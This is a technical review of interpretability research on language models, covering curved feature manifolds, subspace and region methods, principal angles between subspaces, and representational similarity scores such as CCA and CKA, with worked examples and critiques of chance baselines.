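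They attribute the bending to later layers reading activations through linear projections. If a feature's values z lie along a straight line, a projection can return only z, rescaled and shifted, whereas if they lie along the curve (z, z², z³), it can return any cubic polynomial in z. Bending through extra dimensions therefore lets later layers read more functions of the same value.

*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) turned this idea into a method that searches for the functions a linear probe can read most accurately. Modell applied it to how Llama 2 7B represents the release dates of about 29,500 songs, films and books. The most readable function was nearly the year itself, but several other functions were also readable, and a rotation of the top five roughly separated the decades. For places in the United States, a linear probe could predict the most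 readable function more accurately than latitude or longitude.

### How a model uses a curved count

In text with a fixed line width, a language model has to predict where each line ends. It receives tokens, not characters, so it must work out how many characters are in the current line, compare this count with the width of earlier lines and check whether the next word fits. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

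They averaged the model's early activations for each character count from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95% of the variation among these averages, which lay along a twisting curve that resembled a helix in the first three components. Ten dictionary directions covered the curve, with two or three active at a time, much like the fragments that Bhalla and colleagues found. A linear probe could also predict the count with an R² of 0.985, which someone might have mistaken for evidence of a single direction.

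The curve lets the model compare two counts with a dot product. In a simplified version, the counts lie on a circle at 2° per character, so a count c is at 2c° and a line width w is at 2w°. The dot product of the two unit vectors is cos(2(w − c)°), which peaks when the count equals the width. If an attention head first rotates the counts forward by 10°, the peak moves to c = w − 5, so the head responds most strongly five characters before the end of the line, whatever the width. If the counts lay along a straight line instead of a circle, the dot product would be c times w, which keeps growing with c instead of peaking near the width.

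Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this with the real curves. In the model's activations, the cosine between the vectors for counts and widths is at most about 0.25. After a head's learned matrices transform them, the cosine is close to 1 for counts slightly below the width. The head then attends to the previous line break, which signals that the end of the line is near. A single head gives similar outputs whether 5 or 17 characters are left, so the researchers predicted that the model would need more heads with different offsets, and they found them.

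They also explain why the curve ripples through six dimensions. Placing 150 distinguishable counts on a straight line would make some activations much longer than others, but a curve can separate the counts while keeping the lengths similar. A curve in few dimensions has to fold back towards itself, so as two counts get further apart, their similarity falls, rises and falls again. A simulation of 100 points in six dimensions, each attracting its neighbours and repelling all other points, produced the same pattern.

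To check that the model uses the count, the researchers replaced its average activation for the true count with the average for a different one. Making this change within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to alter whether the model broke the line. This test needs only the flat subspace, but the curve matters for explaining how the heads compare counts, because the rotation works only if the counts lie in order.

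The ten dictionary directions describe the same computation as the curve, but with many more pieces and interactions. Gurnee and colleagues call this a "complexity tax", and they argue for the curve mainly because it gives a simpler explanation. They had first tried to find the mechanism with probes and failed, and the dictionary directions then led them to the curve. They could trace it because they knew the true count for every token, but few concepts come with such a label.

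### Moving along the curve

If the curve matters, moving along it should have more orderly effects than moving along a straight line that cuts across it. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested this on questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They fitted one curve through Llama 3.1 8B's average activations for each answer and another through its average output probabilities. When they moved the activation along the first curve, the answer passed through the days in order, but when they moved it along a straight line, the answer jumped between non-adjacent days. On average over four tasks, the outputs along the curve were also about 2.8 times closer to the model's natural outputs than those along the straight line.

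Distances told a similar story. The table shows how strongly two ways of measuring distance between activations correlated with distance along the output curve.

| Task | Along the activation curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Some of this agreement is built in, because both curves pass through the same values in the same order, so both distances grow with the number of steps between two values. The steering result is also less surprising given that the curved path runs through the average activations for the days in between.

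Wurgaft and colleagues ran a reverse test, whose results are harder to explain in another way. They started from a path through natural outputs and searched a 32-dimensional subspace for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the activations they found matched the fitted curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the figures were only 0.47 and 0.24.

### Regions with their own centres

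Fitting such a curve requires labelled values in a known order. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, avoid this by covering activation space with many small, nearly flat regions, much as short straight segments can approximate a circle. Their method, a mixture of factor analyzers, assumes that each activation y comes from one region i:

y = μᵢ + Wᵢz + noise.

The vector μᵢ is the region's centre. The columns of Wᵢ are the directions in which activations vary around it, and z lists the coordinates along them. As with a block, only the subspace that these columns span is meaningful. The method has three steps:

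1. Cluster a sample of activations and use the cluster averages as the first centres.
2. Adjust the centres, directions, noise and frequencies of the regions to make the recorded activations as probable as possible.
3. For a new activation, calculate how likely each region is to have produced it, and the activation's coordinates within that region.

Shafran and colleagues trained models with up to 32,000 regions, and ten directions per region, on 100 million activations from Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 2 2B. One narrow region centred on the word "National", and its directions separated uses such as sports leagues and government committees. A broader region covered genres of fiction. Some concepts, such as emotions, extended over several regions. In a sample of 670 regions, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours. An analyst may therefore still have to reassemble a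 concept from pieces, as with a sparse autoencoder.

The researchers compared how much of each method's reconstruction people could interpret, weighting each piece by its length. Regions scored 96% and sparse autoencoders 29%, but the researchers tested the two methods differently. A region's reconstruction has just two main pieces, the centre and the offset from it, and annotators judged the offset by comparing the activation with its neighbours in the region. For the autoencoders, a language model checked many features against existing written descriptions. The gap is large enough to be interesting, but its exact size means little.

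A second comparison asked whether each method could isolate a variable that the model uses, such as a city's continent, so that changing it would change the answer as intended. The multiple-choice task concerned the position of the right answer. These are the accuracies for Gemma 2 2B, with DAS, a method that learns a subspace from labelled examples, as a supervised reference:

| Variable | Autoencoder | Regions | Centres only | DAS |
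|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 71.7% | 85.7% | 86% | 84.2% |
| Language | 58.9% | 64.0% | 64% | 69.7% |
| Country | 56.1% | 60.0% | 59% | 67.7% |
| Multiple-choice position | 64.9% | 80.2% | 39% | 92.0% |

The centres carry nearly all the useful information about geography, but the multiple-choice task also needs the variation inside regions.

Shafran and colleagues steered the models by moving the activation part of the way towards a region's centre, and compared this with adding a multiple of an autoencoder feature's direction. They scored the resulting text for relevance and fluency. The median score for regions was about twice that for autoencoders in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, apart from one weak layer. Prompting and a supervised steering method scored higher than both. The steering test used only the centres, so it supports treating locations as units but does not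 test the local subspaces.

### The reply from the subspace side

Defenders of subspaces can accept that concepts are curved. Fel and colleagues first find the block, then look for the curve inside it. The length of a block's contribution shows how strongly the concept is present, and the principal components of its contributions show how the concept varies. This method doesn't require knowing the concept or the order of its values beforehand. It works less well when two blocks share a feature, as Jerpelea and Ananthram saw with a helix, because each block then shows only part of the shape.

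The subspace that contains a feature must also have few dimensions, and the feature's low intrinsic dimension does not guarantee this. Fel and colleagues expect the subspace to be small in neural networks because features that span many dimensions would interfere with each other. If s features are active at once and each spans b dimensions, their subspaces can be independent only if s·b is at most d, the dimension of the activation space.

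Their main objection to regions is that a mixture cannot add features. Suppose "red" contributes (4, 0) to an activation and "triangle" contributes (0, 4). A red triangle is then at (4, 4). A mixture with one region centred on each contribution can only average the two with weights that sum to 1, and equal weights give (2, 2). A third region could represent red triangles, but the mixture would then need a region for every combination of colour and shape. Variation inside the regions can represent some of these combinations, but only along the directions each region has learned.

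On Fel and colleagues' artificial data, the region method recovered features with an R² of only 0.38. When the researchers kept its learned subspaces but added their contributions instead of averaging them, the score rose to 0.88. But those data were built as sums, so the test does not show whether real activations are sums too. A sum can also include curved features. Modell's 2026 method treats an activation as a sum in which each concept contributes a point on its own manifold.

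### Evidence that would favour separate centres

An affine subspace is a flat space that need not pass through the origin. *MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compared affine subspaces with directions, subspaces through the origin and fitted curves, using six concepts such as animals and countries in four language models. The researchers drew random points from each shape, moved the model's activation towards them and checked whether the output stayed on the concept and covered its full range. Affine subspaces steered more reliably than directions or subspaces through the origin and covered more of the concept. Much of the advantage came from the offset, which was the concept's average activation. Fitted curves were competitive for ordered concepts such as years, but no method consistently beat prompting.

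The benefit from the offset is consistent with separate centres, but an additive model would also predict it. The intervention replaces part of the activation with the sampled point. If activations are sums, the average activation for animals includes the average contribution of everything else in the text, such as grammar and position. A point from a subspace through the origin lacks those contributions, so moving towards it removes information that the model needs.

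A fairer test would offset every subspace by the average of all activations. It would also give each subspace one more dimension than the affine subspace it is compared with, because the difference between the concept's average and the general average can add a direction. If offsetting by the concept's own average still gave better results, the case for regions would be stronger.

A more direct test uses combinations of features. If features add, changing "red" to "blue" should shift the activation by the same vector for a triangle as for a square. If the shift instead depends on the region, and local directions predict it better on new examples than one shared subspace does, regions are the better description.

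Varying a feature's intensity could also distinguish the two views. In an additive model, weaker examples of a feature should contribute shorter vectors in the same direction, whereas there is no particular reason to expect a region to stretch towards the origin. The calendar circles that Engels and colleagues found do form cones in plots of sparse autoencoder reconstructions, as an additive model predicts. But these reconstructions are themselves sums of directions, so the test needs repeating on the original activations.

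## Measuring angles between subspaces inside language models

Whatever shape a feature's values trace, they lie in a flat subspace of activation space, and principal angles compare that subspace's position with another's. Researchers have used these angles to follow a subspace through a model's layers, compare tasks, see what further training changes, and check whether fresh data lead to the same subspace. They usually reduce the angles to one number, whose meaning depends on how they found the subspaces and on the value expected for unrelated subspaces.

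### From one layer to the next

In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) trained a "lens" for each layer to see where it holds the information behind a model's next-token prediction. The lens changes an activation y into y + Ay + b, so that the model's final step can decode the eventual prediction from it. The k directions of y to which the matrix A responds most strongly span what the researchers call the predictive readout subspace.

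Lombardo and colleagues averaged the cosines of the principal angles between each layer's subspace and the next layer's in eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The average typically rose over the early layers, stayed nearly level, and fell towards the end. These three phases took up 20%, 59% and 21% of the layers on average. In larger models, most of the extra layers went to the middle phase, which grew by about 0.9 layers for each layer added in Qwen2.5 and 0.6 in OLMo2. Lombardo and colleagues suggest that the first phase assembles candidates for the next token, the middle phase promotes one over the others, and the last phase converts it into a form that the final step can use.

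They give no random baseline, but we can calculate one. They varied k from 1% to 50% of the model's dimensions, and random subspaces score higher as k grows:

| Share of dimensions kept | Average cosine for random subspaces |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 |
| 5% | 0.19 |
| 15% | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.64 |

An average cosine of 0.6 would therefore be well above chance at 5% but below chance at 50%. But the baseline is the same at every layer of a given model, so it cannot explain the rise and fall.

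The procedure locates one bend in each half of the network, so it always returns three phases, even for a smooth hump. Some measures that do not use the lens support the boundaries. The activations spread over more and more dimensions until about the first boundary, and the vectors that layers add to them grow up to ten times longer in the last phase. But the lens's accuracy at predicting the final token improves smoothly throughout, including at both boundaries.

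The readout subspace also omits information that the final step can already decode, because the lens passes y through unchanged and A describes only the correction Ay that it adds. Near the end of the network little remains to correct, so the strongest directions of A may become partly arbitrary, which would also lower the similarity between neighbouring layers. Training two lenses for the same layer and comparing their subspaces would show how much of the fall in similarity is noise.

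### Months, weekdays and plain addition

*Arithmetic in the Wild* compares how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" with how it handles weekdays, hours and plain sums. For each task, the researchers used DAS to find the subspaces of the last token's activation that hold the starting value, the number to add and the answer. DAS learns a subspace by swapping activations between prompts. The best subspaces had 8 dimensions for months and weekdays and 14 to 16 for hours and sums.

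The researchers fitted each task separately, but the subspaces for the same variable still overlapped across tasks, most clearly around layer 18. Their average cosine was well above that of 1,000 pairs of random 16-dimensional subspaces. In Llama's 4,096 dimensions, such random pairs have an average cosine of only about 0.05, and their smallest angle is typically about 83°.

But random directions in the whole space may set too low a baseline. Activations on similar prompts vary mainly along a limited number of directions, and the researchers started each DAS search within the span of the directions that explained 90% of the variance. If two tasks shared 100 such directions, random 16-dimensional subspaces within their span would have an average cosine of about 0.35. A score of 0.3 would then be six times the whole-space baseline but would not be evidence of a shared variable. The peak around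 layer 18 is more informative than the size of the scores, because general similarity between the prompts would not obviously produce a peak there.

The strongest evidence that the tasks share a mechanism comes from swapping activations between them. The researchers took the activation for "six months after August", projected it onto the two tasks' combined subspace, and inserted the result into an unrelated addition prompt. They then checked whether the model answered 14, the sum of 6 and 8 (August's number). Swaps like this gave the expected sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high as correct, and never produced a month. The model must therefore store the sum from the months prompt where it can use it in the addition prompt. Llama seems to add 6 and 8 first, then convert 14 to February.

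This qualifies the earlier evidence for calendar circles. Engels and colleagues changed Llama's answers by moving the starting day around its circle. But at layer 18, where the model combines the two inputs, the researchers could not find a circle for the answer. One appeared reliably only in layers 22–25. The model was right on every month question whose sum was at most 12, but on only 55% of those that went past December. If it added by rotating around a circle, it should do equally well on both. The two results are compatible if the circle stores which day or month the question mentions and the model does the sum elsewhere.

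The researchers also used the addition subspace to find the neurons that compute the sum. For every neuron in that part of layer 18, they measured the cosine between the vector it adds to the activation and the 16-dimensional subspace for the answer. A random vector would score about 0.06. Only 28 neurons, or 0.2% of the total, scored above 0.4. Switching them off cut accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%, whereas switching off all the others in that part of the layer left it at 86%. Repeating the search with the subspaces for months, weekdays and hours found almost only neurons from these 28.

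### Domains that do not share a subspace

The result is different for hierarchies. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) studied chains such as Osaka, Japan, Eastern Asia in five domains: places, people, organizations, organisms and research topics. For each domain and level, they approximated the model's step from a child to its parent with a linear map averaged over eight examples. For Llama 3.1 8B, they kept the 160 input directions to which each map responds most strongly. The maps identified the right parent in 52–93% of cases, depending on the domain, and edits based on them changed the model's answer as intended in 35–67%.

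The projector overlap between these subspaces was consistently lower across domains than within one. Unrelated subspaces of this size would have an overlap of about 0.04 (160/4,096). In a transfer test, Sakata and colleagues found that a map trained on one domain often still identified parents in another, but edits based on it worked far less well. Domains therefore seem to share information that a probe can read, but differ more in the directions that affect the answer, a distinction the overlap does not capture.

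They also conclude that the hierarchies have a similar shape in every domain. To compare shapes, they used persistent homology, which records how points merge into clusters and form loops as a ball around each point grows. Principal angles could not have shown this similarity, because two identical shapes can lie in perpendicular subspaces. Measured by persistent homology, hierarchical domains were typically 0.3–2.5 apart, and about 4.3 from ordinary collections of nouns. Some of that gap may come from processing, because the researchers passed the hierarchical points through the learned map and scaled them to length 1, but took the nouns' activations straight from the model.

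### What further training moves

Wang and colleagues used projector overlap to compare two ways of training Llama 3.1 8B further. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to imitate example answers, while direct preference optimization (DPO) teaches it to favour one answer over another. They used each method to increase or decrease repetition and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes).

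They trained a classifier to pick out a few dozen neurons associated with a behaviour, then used the main axes along which those neurons' activity varied to define the behaviour's subspace. The distances they report imply 22 to 25 dimensions for repetition and 28 or 29 for sycophancy. The table gives the overlap between the subspaces before and after training.

| Training | More repetition | Less repetition | More sycophancy | Less sycophancy |
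|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| DPO | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| SFT, then DPO | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

The mean principal angle was 25.1° after SFT and 7.6° after DPO. Wang and colleagues conclude that SFT tends to rewrite the geometry behind a behaviour, whereas DPO mostly changes how the model uses that geometry.

The baseline here is much higher than in the other studies because the space includes only the selected neurons. For sycophancy, 92 neurons were selected across all runs, so random 29-dimensional subspaces would have an overlap of about 0.32. For repetition, the paper gives 26 neurons, which is inconsistent with its other figures. Two 23-dimensional subspaces of a 26-dimensional space must share at least 20 dimensions, so their overlap would be at least 0.87, but the table has values of 0.60.

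A bigger problem is that DPO hardly changed the behaviour. The models' preference for sycophantic answers ended at 0.65 or 0.33 after SFT, depending on the direction of training, but at 0.47 or 0.44 after DPO. The DPO model trained to repeat more produced slightly less repetition than the one trained to repeat less. Training that barely affects a behaviour should barely move its subspace, whatever the method. A fairer test would compare SFT and DPO models whose behaviour had changed by the same amount.

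Some of the small movement under DPO may not come from training either. In the sycophancy runs, the overlap fell to 0.95 after 6 steps and was still 0.94 after 60. Two estimates of the subspace from the same model might differ enough to explain much of that initial drop.

"Rewriting" may also be too strong a word for what SFT does. After SFT, Wang and colleagues tested how well the original subspace still separated examples with the behaviour from examples without it. It did about 94–97% as well as the new subspace in three of the four runs, and 81% as well in the fourth. SFT may have mostly moved axes that account for a lot of variation but matter little for the behaviour.

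### Finding the same subspace again

A subspace can be reproducible even when its basis is not, and principal angles ignore changes of basis.

Tanvir and Zhong (2026) used this in *Fisher-IRG* to test two ways of finding the subspace that carries a sentence's meaning. For each of 1,800 sentences, they had ten paraphrases and 64 versions with a changed meaning. Their method, Fisher-IRG, selects directions in which a small change to the activation affects the model's prediction strongly around the changed versions but weakly around the paraphrases. An earlier method, Cov-IRG, selects directions in which the activations themselves move a lot when the meaning changes and little when it doesn't.

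They applied each method to different samples of the variants and measured the geodesic distance between the resulting subspaces, averaged over subspaces of 8, 16 and 32 dimensions. In seven language models, the distance was 2.33–2.96 for Fisher-IRG and 2.43–3.06 for Cov-IRG. Random subspaces in 4,096 dimensions would be about 6.3 apart, so both methods are far more consistent than chance. Fisher-IRG's distances were smaller in every language model and in all three image models tested, but only by 2–5%. Each sentence had just ten paraphrases, so the samples may have shared some, which would make both methods look more consistent than they are.

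At 16 dimensions, two estimates by the same method overlapped by roughly 0.7 or more, but a Fisher-IRG subspace and a Cov-IRG subspace overlapped by less than 0.02. The average cosine between Fisher-IRG and Cov-IRG subspaces was 0.06–0.07 in the language models, about what random subspaces would give. In the image models it was 0.07–0.08, below the 0.12 expected by chance in those models' 768 dimensions.

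Two methods can each find a stable subspace from the same data, and the two subspaces can be unrelated, so reproducibility does not show that a subspace carries the meaning. Tanvir and Zhong also tested whether a paraphrase lay closer to the original sentence than a changed version did. The paraphrase was closer in 95.9% of comparisons within the Fisher-IRG subspace, against 94.9% for the full activations. It was closer in 91.4% within the Cov-IRG subspace, no better than the 91.6% for a random subspace.

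### When the angles were needed

Projector overlap can be computed without finding the principal angles. With orthonormal bases, it equals the sum of the squared cosines between every vector of one basis and every vector of the other, divided by k. For two 16-dimensional subspaces, that means computing 256 cosines. Sakata and colleagues and Wang and colleagues would have gotten the same overlaps from these cosines, and Tanvir and Zhong could have seen just as clearly that their two methods disagree.

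Lombardo and colleagues' phases and Tanvir and Zhong's reproducibility results depend on comparing whole subspaces. In both studies, the same directions can appear in a different order, so comparing each vector only with its counterpart would have been misleading. The search for addition neurons also depends on comparing whole subspaces. The 28 neurons form groups whose output vectors are perpendicular to those of other groups, so looking for neurons similar to any one of them would have missed most of the rest. In the comparison between arithmetic tasks, the swaps established the shared mechanism that the angles only suggested.

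All of these studies summarize the angles, and a summary can hide what changed. After DPO training for more repetition, Wang and colleagues report an overlap of 0.96, a mean angle of 3.59° and a projection distance of 1.00, which together imply 25 dimensions. At least two very different sets of angles fit these figures almost exactly:

| Principal angles | Overlap | Mean angle | Projection distance | Geodesic distance |
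|---|---|---|---|---|
| one of 90°, 24 of 0° | 0.96 | 3.6° | 1.00 | 1.57 |
| two of 45°, 23 of 0° | 0.96 | 3.6° | 1.00 | 1.11 |

In the first case, training replaced one direction completely and left the other 24 unchanged. If the lost direction was the one that drove repetition, DPO would have rewritten the mechanism despite the high overlap. In the second case, two directions tilted, and each still has a cosine of 0.71 with its old position. The first case seems more likely, because a direction turns by exactly 90° if the classifier drops one neuron and picks another. That would be a change in the analysts' selection, and possibly not in the model. The list of 25 angles would distinguish the two cases.

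## Comparing whole networks as subspaces

The studies in the previous section compared subspaces within one model, or in the same model before and after further training. Two separately trained networks don't share an activation space. They may have different numbers of neurons, and even when the numbers match, nothing links the fifth neuron of one to the fifth neuron of the other. Researchers compare such networks with representational similarity measures, which score how alike the networks' activations are on the same inputs. Several of these measures use principal angles, but between subspaces of a space other than activation space.

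### Activation space and example space

Suppose we run n inputs through a layer of p neurons and write the activations in a table X, with one row per input and one column per neuron. Each row is a point in activation space, which has one axis per neuron. Each column contains one neuron's responses to all the inputs, so it is a point in example space, which has one axis per input. If we run the same n inputs through a second network and write its activations in a table Y, the columns represent different neurons, but they are points in the same example space as the columns of X.

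The plane of a weekday circle is a subspace of activation space, whereas the columns of X span a subspace of example space. This span contains every pattern of responses that a weighted sum of the neurons can produce. A linear probe computes such a weighted sum, so comparing the two networks' spans means comparing what linear probes can read from them on these inputs.

Researchers usually centre the tables first by subtracting each neuron's average response, which makes the cosine between two columns equal to their correlation. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of the first network's neurons and the weighted sum of the second's that correlate most strongly, then repeats the search among sums uncorrelated with the earlier ones. This is the same search that defines the principal angles between the two spans in example space, so the canonical correlations ρ₁, ρ₂, …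 are the cosines of those angles.

### From projectors to CCA and CKA

Let the columns of Q and R be orthonormal bases of the spans of X and Y, and suppose that both spans have p dimensions. Their projectors are QQᵀ and RRᵀ. The trace of a product stays the same when its last factor moves to the front, so

tr(QQᵀRRᵀ) = tr(RᵀQQᵀR) = the sum of the squared entries of RᵀQ = ρ₁² + … + ρₚ².

Dividing by p gives the projector overlap. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) calls the same quantity the mean squared CCA correlation, and divides by the smaller dimension when the subspaces differ in dimension.

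Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) replaces each projector with a table of dot products. The entry of XXᵀ for two inputs is the dot product of their activations. This table can also be written as λ₁u₁u₁ᵀ + λ₂u₂u₂ᵀ + …, where the uᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors in example space and each λᵢ is proportional to the variance of the activations along one principal component. The projector QQᵀ is the same sum with every λᵢ replaced by 1. If YYᵀ has vectors wⱼ and weights μⱼ, the two scores are

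CCA = Σ (uᵢ·wⱼ)² / p

CKA = Σ λᵢμⱼ(uᵢ·wⱼ)² / √(Σλᵢ² × Σμⱼ²).

Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025) write both scores in this form in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*. CCA weights every overlap equally, while CKA gives more weight to overlaps between high-variance directions.

### An example in which they disagree

Networks A and B each have one neuron for colour and one for shape, but A responds more strongly to colour and B to shape:

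| Input | A, colour | A, shape | B, colour | B, shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Red triangle | 2 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Blue square | −2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Blue triangle | −2 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The two colour columns are multiples of each other, and so are the two shape columns. Both networks therefore span the same plane in example space, so both principal angles are 0° and CCA is 1. The weights for colour and shape are 16 and 4 in A, and 4 and 16 in B, so CKA is (16 × 4 + 4 × 16)/(16² + 4²), or 0.47. CKA is lower because the distances between inputs differ between the networks. In A, the red square is 2 units from the red triangle and 4 from the blue square, and in B these distances are swapped.

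One argument for CCA is that the difference it ignores may not affect what the network does. If an invertible matrix M changes the activations from X to XM, the next layer can replace its weights W with M⁻¹W and produce the same output. Kornblith and colleagues accept this but argue that scale still matters, because gradient descent learns fastest along high-variance directions and networks trained from different random starting points develop similar large principal components. In their experiments, CKA could match the corresponding layers of such networks, while earlier scores failed. However, *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that two networks can compute the same function even if their linear CKA is not close to 1.

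### When CCA is always 1

Centred columns sum to zero, so they lie in a subspace of n − 1 dimensions, and any n − 1 linearly independent columns span it. Once both networks have that many independent neurons, their projectors are identical and CCA is 1, even if the activations are random numbers. Kornblith and colleagues prove that every score unaffected by invertible linear changes has the same problem. If two tables both have rank n and the same number of columns, some invertible matrix turns one into the other, so such a score cannot distinguish them.

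CCA can be misleading well before this point. Two unrelated p-dimensional spans have an expected overlap of p/(n − 1), by the same argument as for random subspaces of activation space. For 768 neurons, this baseline is 0.77 with 1,000 inputs and 0.077 with 10,000. A layer with 4,096 neurons needs about 82,000 inputs to lower the baseline to 0.05.

CKA also has a nonzero baseline for unrelated networks. If two networks each have p neurons, and their activations on n inputs are independent and Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, their expected CKA is about p/(n + p). With 1,024 inputs, this is 0.43 for 768 neurons and 0.80 for 4,096. Real activations concentrate their variance in fewer directions, which lowers the baseline but does not remove it. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) therefore argues for a corrected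 estimate.

### What other scores treat as equivalent

CCA gives a direction with almost no variance as much weight as the direction with the most, which makes it sensitive to noise. *SVCCA* (2017) introduced a version that first drops the principal components with the least variance. It used the average canonical correlation between the remaining components to track how each layer approaches its final state during training. The score depends on how many components we keep. Suppose networks A and B represent only colour and shape, but colour accounts for 80% of the variance in A and shape for 80% in B. If we keep enough components to explain 99% of the variance, we keep both features and the score is 1. If we keep only enough to explain 75%, we compare colour in A with shape in B, and the score is 0.

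Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps every component but gives more weight to canonical correlations that account for more of the first network's activity. Suppose B represented size instead of shape, and size were uncorrelated with both colour and shape. The canonical correlations would be 1 for colour and 0 for the other pair, averaging 0.5. PWCCA would give 0.67 with A as the first network, because colour accounts for most of A's activity, but 0.33 with B first, because size accounts for most of B's.

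Procrustes distance treats each network's activations as a cloud of points. It rotates or reflects one cloud to match the other as closely as possible, then measures the remaining distance. Because it allows reflections, it ignores handedness. No rotation brings A and B closer together, so their distance is √8, or about 2.83. If we first scale both clouds to the same size, we can instead report the distance as an angle, here 36.9°.

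Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, turned this into a general recipe:

1. Choose how to preprocess the activations.
2. Choose which alignments to allow, such as renumbering the neurons or rotating the whole space.
3. Find the allowed alignment that brings the networks closest together, and report the remaining distance or angle.

Two networks are equivalent if the remaining distance is zero. The recipe gives a proper distance if the alignments can be combined and undone and all of them preserve the distances between points. Stretching one neuron's responses changes those distances, so it can't be one of the alignments. To ignore such stretching, researchers whiten the activations during preprocessing, transforming them linearly so that their variance is equal in every direction. Partial whitening gives measures between Procrustes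 and CCA. The angle between A and B falls from 36.9° without whitening to 28.1° at the halfway point and 0° with full whitening. With full whitening, the angle is the arccosine of the average canonical correlation.

The arccosine is needed to satisfy the triangle inequality. Suppose three one-neuron networks have response columns at 0°, 30° and 60° in a plane of example space. With distance defined as 1 minus the correlation, neighbouring networks are 0.13 apart, but the outer two are 0.50 apart, more than the two steps combined. This could distort the results of a clustering algorithm. With angles, the two 30° steps add up to exactly the 60° between the outer networks.

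| Measure | Changes it ignores | Result for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| CCA | Any invertible linear change | 1 |
| SVCCA | The same, if it keeps the same subspace | 1 or 0, depending on the cutoff |
| PWCCA | Overall scaling | 1 |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, reflection and overall scaling | 0.47 |
| Procrustes angle | Rotation, reflection and overall scaling | 36.9° |
| Neuron matching | Renumbering of neurons | Distance of 2.83 |

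*Soft Matching Distance* (2023) extends neuron matching to networks of different sizes by letting one neuron match parts of several others.

A score that allows more flexible alignments can miss more differences. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, tested which scores could separate 35 image models into families by architecture and training method. The gap between average scores within and across families was 3.91 standard deviations for CKA, 3.59 for soft matching and 3.95 for representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates the two networks' tables of dissimilarities between inputs. Unrestricted linear regression, which predicts one network's activations from the other's, separated the families less well.

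### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one learns from images and another from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Part of their evidence was that similarity scores between language and image models rose with the models' capability.

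Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that more capable models are usually wider and deeper, and that both can raise similarity scores by chance. Greater width raises the score expected by chance for each pair of layers. Greater depth adds more pairs, and researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Models with 32 and 24 layers have 768 pairs, and the highest of 768 chance scores will be well above a typical one.

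Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by recomputing the reported score on shuffled data:

1. Shuffle the rows of one model's tables so that its activations no longer belong to the same inputs as the other's. Use the same shuffle for every layer.
2. Recompute all the layer scores and record the highest. Repeat this a few hundred times.
3. Find the threshold τ that only about 5% of these chance results exceed.
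4. Replace the real score s with (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or with 0 if that is negative.

A raw score of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.80 becomes 0.25, while a perfect score remains 1.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of language and image models, using 1,024 images with matching text. Linear CKA's correlation with the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and Procrustes distance's fell from 0.89 to 0.39. But the correlation stayed near 0.85 for the share of each input's ten nearest neighbours that two models have in common. The chance level of this share is 10/1,023, or about 0.01, regardless of width. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which inputs are close to each other.

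The re-test removes much of the evidence for convergence in overall geometry but does not rule it out. Some models had eight times as many dimensions as there were inputs, which puts the CKA score expected by chance close to its maximum. Using tens of thousands of inputs would lower that chance score and make the test stronger.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that the re-test changed two things at once. The neighbour measure is local and compares only which inputs are related, whereas CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. To separate these differences, the paper connects all 1,024 inputs in each model with the shortest possible network of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and counts the links that two models share. This score also rose with capability after calibration. The trend flattened when the lengths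 of the shared links also had to agree, and the same happened with nearest neighbours. The paper concludes that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

The spanning tree reflects local as well as global structure. When all distances differ, it contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and those links make up at least half of the tree. This may help explain why the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.97 across the model pairs. The evidence that distances agree less is stronger, because You and colleagues found the same pattern with cosine similarity and with an alternative, curved geometry.

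### Similar networks with low scores

The correction for width matters when researchers have many neurons and few inputs. Neuroscientists often have the opposite problem, because they can record only a small fraction of the neurons in a brain area. Kang and colleagues show that sampling so few neurons lowers both CCA and CKA. The principal components of a small sample differ from those of the whole population, and the components with the least variance differ most.

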